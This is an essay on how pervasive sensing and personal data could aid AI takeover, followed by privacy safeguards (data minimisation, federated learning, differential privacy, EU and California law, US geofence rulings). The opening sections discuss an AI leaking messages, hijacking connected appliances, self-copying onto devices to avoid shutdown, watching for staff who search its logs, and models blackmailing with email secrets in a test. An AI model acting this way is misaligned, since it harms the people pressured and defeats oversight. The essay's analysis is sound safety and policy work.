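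Amodei also warns that during a takeover by surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a moment when it was obvious what was happening. An AI system acting for itself could exploit the same uncertainty. If officials lost their jobs after private messages leaked, outsiders might be unable to tell whether a minister had ordered the leaks, a rival had hacked the messages or an AI system had released them for its own reasons.

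A third possibility, noted in the Singapore document, is that AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer have much control. Sotala describes a similar future, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another because it brings in money, even though they know it is risky. Sensors would contribute by making the AI systems better at their jobs. Neither people nor AI systems would need to threaten or deceive anyone, so leverage over individuals would hardly matter.

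### Connected switches and motors

Actuators matter most to an AI system acting for itself, because they can affect people without persuading them. A government already has police officers who can lock doors, but an AI system without human helpers would have only the equipment it could access.

Some of that equipment is poorly protected. Sotala cites studies that found huge numbers of industrial control systems connected directly to the internet with no security. He also describes an attack in Ukraine in which hackers cut power to about half the homes in one region by disconnecting three electrical substations. The attackers didn't need to know what those households were like, but they got into the power companies' networks by sending employees deceptive emails. Knowledge of a few people can therefore help an attacker reach machines that affect many others.

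An attacker can do very little with one connected appliance but much more with a large number. Switching on a million 2-kilowatt heaters would add 2 gigawatts to electricity demand, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. In 2018 Saleh Soltan and two colleagues at Princeton University showed in simulations that switching many such appliances at once could cause blackouts. The danger comes from control of the switches, so an attacker would need no record of who was at home.

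Control can also be used as a threat. Someone who can turn off a family's heating in January has leverage over them even if they have no secrets, and the threat works on far more than one in 20 people. Depending on connected equipment is more dangerous than merely having it. Most homes still have a manual switch, and the family can unplug the device, but a hospital or a water company may not be able to do so quickly.

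Amodei doubts that an AI system would need robots, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. A system with money could hire someone online to collect a parcel or repair a server. The person might never learn who had hired them, so the system would not need a robot or a secret to blackmail them with.

Connected devices are also small computers, so an AI system trying to avoid being shut down might be able to run copies of itself on them. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android televisions and smart ovens within months. A television could host a copy even if its camera and microphone were broken, but current frontier models are far too large to run on one.

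### Would a capable system need pervasive sensing?

Sotala argues that an AI system could be catastrophic without being superhuman at everything, if it had enough of one crucial ability, such as hacking, designing biological weapons or manipulating people. He also points out that ordinary human intelligence is enough to do enormous damage, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. None of these abilities depends on sensors in homes, though such sensors would help an AI manipulate people.

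An AI system may also gain power without leverage over particular people. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong. Employees are free to ignore its advice, but nobody wants to risk their job by doing so. The system needs good information about the company's business, but not sensor data such as employees' heart rates.

A more promising role for sensors is feedback. Sotala accepts that even a superintelligent system couldn't predict everything, and compares it to an expert game player, who can't work out a winning strategy from the first move but adapts better than a novice as the game goes on. Adapting depends less on forecasts and more on up-to-date information. A system trying to hide a plan would gain much more from noticing within minutes that an employee had started searching its logs than from predicting which employee will become suspicious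 next month.

Sensing is probably most valuable to an AI system of intermediate ability. A weak system can't do much with what it learns. A system as strong as the one Amodei imagines could out-argue strangers, break into computers and earn money, so private facts would be one resource among many. A system in between could read thousands of messages and recognise a useful secret, but would lack better ways to achieve its goals. The models in the blackmail test fit that description fairly well, and all the information they used was in office email.

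## What laws and privacy techniques can stop

A company, government or AI system that uses data against a person must first obtain a record. It often then has to link that record to others and infer something from them before acting on the result. Most safeguards interrupt only one of these steps. For example, a ban on using a prediction doesn't prevent theft of the records behind it.

### Collecting less

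Data minimisation means collecting only what a purpose requires and deleting it afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires this, and California has a similar rule. An AI assistant that books trips, for example, would have access to a calendar but not to ten years of email. The models in the blackmail test discovered an affair by reading email, which this assistant could not do.

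In August 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforced the rule against LocateSmarter, a data broker that had required people to give their postal address and part of their Social Security number before it would stop selling their data. According to National Law Review's *A Handful of Opt-Outs and a Six-Figure Fine* (2026), the settlement called it "no surprise" that hardly anyone had asked it to stop.

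A company can also leave the data on the user's device and process them there. Google used to store the location history of hundreds of millions of users on its servers, accurate to about 20 metres and updated every two minutes. Police searched it thousands of times a year, using geofence warrants to find out whose phones were near a place at a certain time. La Nación's *La Corte Suprema de EE.UU. limitó el uso policial de datos* (2026) reports that Google moved this history onto users' devices in July 2025, so it no longer has a central database for police to search.

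Police can still seize a phone, and many other apps send location data to their makers. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep this data.

### Training a model without gathering the data

To improve a phone keyboard's suggestions, a company would normally copy what people type to its servers. Federated learning, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, avoids this:

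1. The server sends the current model to a sample of phones.
2. Each phone adjusts the model to fit what its owner has typed.
3. The phone sends back the adjustment but not the typing.
4. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model and starts again.

The adjustments can still reveal the data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed images and text from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each phone's adjustment from the server. Suppose three phones have adjustments of 2, 5 and 8. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its adjustment and the other subtracts from its own. If the numbers are 40 for the first and second phones, 7 for the first and third, and 19 for the second and third, the phones send 49, −16 and −18. These add up to 15, the same as 2 + 5 + 8, but the server can't work out any single phone's adjustment.

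The finished model may also reveal its training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2019 that language models can memorise rare sequences in the text they learn from, such as a credit card number, and that an attacker can extract them. Federated learning doesn't prevent this, because the model learns from the same text wherever the training happens.

### Hiding one person's record

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect what a company publishes. A procedure M is differentially private if

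Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S].

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, M is a partly random procedure that turns a dataset into a statistic or a trained model, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make.

Suppose ε is 1, so e^ε is about 2.72, and a snoop thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a woman's record is in a clinic's dataset. Whatever the clinic publishes, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%, even if the snoop already knows every other patient's record. The maximum is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 99.97% when ε is 8, so a company's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the company also states its ε.

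The usual method is to add random noise. For a count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, the noise typically has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. With ε at 1, an error of one or two patients hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but can make a count of three useless. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. If a watch company publishes a daily count about the same wearers with ε at 1, the guarantee for a 30-day month weakens to ε = 30.

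Organisations often choose large values of ε. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 17.14 for data about people in its 2020 redistricting files, under a slightly looser definition of differential privacy. A bound that weak could let an attacker become nearly certain about a person's data in the worst case, although real attacks may achieve much less.

Even with a small ε, differential privacy doesn't stop a model from using general patterns in its training data to infer things about people. Suppose Kosinski and colleagues had trained an accurate model on Facebook Likes with ε at 0.1. The model would reveal little about whether a particular man was among the volunteers, because it would be almost the same without his record. But it could still estimate his sexual orientation from pages he liked later, whether or not he had taken part.

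### Breaking up joined records

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining users' personal data across their services without consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either agree to have their data combined or pay for a subscription.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected devices obtain the data their devices generate and send that data to another company. This could encourage combining data from different sources, since one app could receive records from someone's car, watch and heating. The Act bars the receiving company from using the data for profiling unless the service the user asked for requires it, and excludes the largest platforms from receiving data this way. The right of access does not cover what the manufacturer has inferred from the data.

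California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete matching records, including inferences, unless an exemption applies, as Mondaq's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) explains. From January 2027 they will have to do so every 30 days, according to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026).

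The platform uses hashing to turn each email address or phone number into a scrambled code. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. Companies also use hashing to join customer lists, so it does little to hide an address from a company that already has it.

According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), by early October 2026, 99% of DROP users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. In late November, the agency reported that DROP had more than 600,000 users, about 1.5% of California's population, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

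These figures come from the brokers' own reports. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy company's blog, points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data, backups and anything it collected directly from the person. The law requires independent audits starting in 2028. The proposed rules would require auditors to test the deletion systems instead of relying mainly on managers' assurances, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026).

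A broker that ignores deletion requests faces a penalty of $200 per request per day, so ignoring 5,000 requests for 45 days could cost it $45 million. Actual penalties have been far smaller. Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments* (2026) lists $116,490 for LocateSmarter, $52,400 for Cybba and $36,400 for SalesIntel. All three had failed to register on time, which matters because DROP sends deletion requests only to registered brokers.

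According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers must also state in their registration whether they shared data in the past year with law enforcement, the federal government or developers of generative AI. The agency has found incorrect entries, so the register is useful but not fully reliable.

### Can a law forbid an inference?

LocateSmarter also inferred that some people were "litigious" because they had filed lawsuits, and sold that label, according to Mondaq's *California Brings First CCPA And Delete Act Enforcement Action Against Data Broker* (2026). A broker can delete such a label, but anyone who still has the court records can recreate it.

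European law treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that could put the name of an official's partner online. It held that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation must get the same special protection as data which state it explicitly. By that reasoning, a company would normally need a person's explicit consent to infer their sexual orientation from Likes.

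The rule is much easier to apply to a spreadsheet with a column headed "gay" than to a recommender that stores each user as a list of numbers. Such a system can show maternity clothes to pregnant women without storing anything labeled "pregnant", so an inspector would have to test what it does for different users.

### Restricting what people may do with predictions

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Lenders used to argue that a credit agency only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the score counts as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

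In October 2024 the Irish data protection authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. In the United States, the FTC announced a settlement in January 2025 that bars General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers had used the agencies' reports to set prices.

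The EU AI Act has banned several uses since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. The betting app that messages a customer after a heavy loss might break the first ban if a court considered his losses significant harm, but tailoring a cosmetics advertisement to introverts almost certainly would not.

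The Act also bans social scoring, which is rating people on their behaviour or predicted personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. It forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

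These bans would not reliably stop a largely rule-based system, as the one in Xinjiang seems to have been, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

### Warrants and purchases

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company, and that they normally need a warrant to do so. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business.

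In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a geofence warrant to get data from Google, including about two hours of Okello Chatrie's locations. The government argued that two hours was much less intrusive than the period in *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on the feature that recorded his location. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was still a search, but it did not decide whether the warrant was valid. *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that a filing in September asked the appeals court to rule that it was not.

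Winning on principle may not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a September 2026 appeals court ruling. The court held that officers conduct a search when they imitate a phone tower to find a phone, but neither the officers nor their department had to pay damages.

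*Chatrie* also did not decide whether agencies may buy location data without a warrant. Salon reports that the FBI's director confirmed such purchases to Congress in March 2026. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove answers "Maybe" to the question of whether they remain lawful.

The Court wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", so the government can argue that buying from a willing seller is different. But if people keep their privacy in data they gave to Google, it is hard to see why they should lose it when an app sells the same kind of data to a broker. Congress could settle the question, and a privacy advocate quoted by CyberScoop called for a ban on government purchases without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed such a ban in 2024, but the Senate did not.

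### What consent can and cannot do

Many of these rules let companies use data however they like if the person agrees. In the United States, consent matters even more for watches and fitness rings, because the federal health privacy law generally doesn't cover their makers.

People often agree to data collection without much of a choice. In *Chatrie*, the Court noted that Google's prompts did not explain how much location data the company would collect, and could suggest that a phone would not "work correctly" unless the user agreed. Refusing can also take a lot of work. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) covers 2024, when Californians had to contact each broker separately. Demand for DROP suggests that this effort had deterred people, although the state also had $7.9 million to publicise DROP.

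Better forms would not solve the deeper problem, which is that friends' data can reveal someone who shares nothing. Suppose a woman is in the address books of 50 people, and each has only a 5% chance of uploading theirs to a social network. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

Her refusal does not change that figure. She also cannot veto a model that researchers or companies trained on volunteers and then applied to her. Consent works best when refusing is easy and the consequences fall mainly on the person who decides, as when a patient asks a clinic for text reminders to drink less alcohol. Data about contacts, guests and passers-by need rules that apply regardless of what any one person has agreed to.

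### The cost of restrictions

Privacy rules can also prevent useful things. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been of little value or depended on careless use of data, but the researchers concluded that consumers lost useful products too. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that, after earlier EU privacy rules took effect, online ads in Europe became about 65% less effective at raising people's intention to buy, compared with ads elsewhere. Less effective ads hurt websites that depend on advertising income.

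Privacy protections can do more serious harm in medicine. Matt Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) simulated the use of a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong amount. When they trained the model with enough differential privacy to stop attackers from inferring patients' genes, the simulated patients had more strokes, bleeding and deaths. Asking every patient for permission can also distort research, because those who agree may differ in age, income or health from those who refuse.

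Laws can allow data collection for research while forbidding harmful uses. A 2008 US law lets scientists study people's genes but bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against them. The European Health Data Space is an EU law that came into force in 2025. From 2029, it will let approved researchers analyse health records in secure systems but forbid anyone to use the records for advertising or to refuse people insurance.

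Such limits can preserve much of the benefit, but they depend on people obeying them and regulators noticing violations. They work best when misuse leaves evidence, such as an unexplained refusal of insurance that a patient can challenge. They offer little protection against a thief, a later government that repeals the law, or an AI system that ignores its operator's rules. It is safer to avoid collecting records whose main danger comes from any of these, such as lists of who attended which political meetings, or to delete them early.
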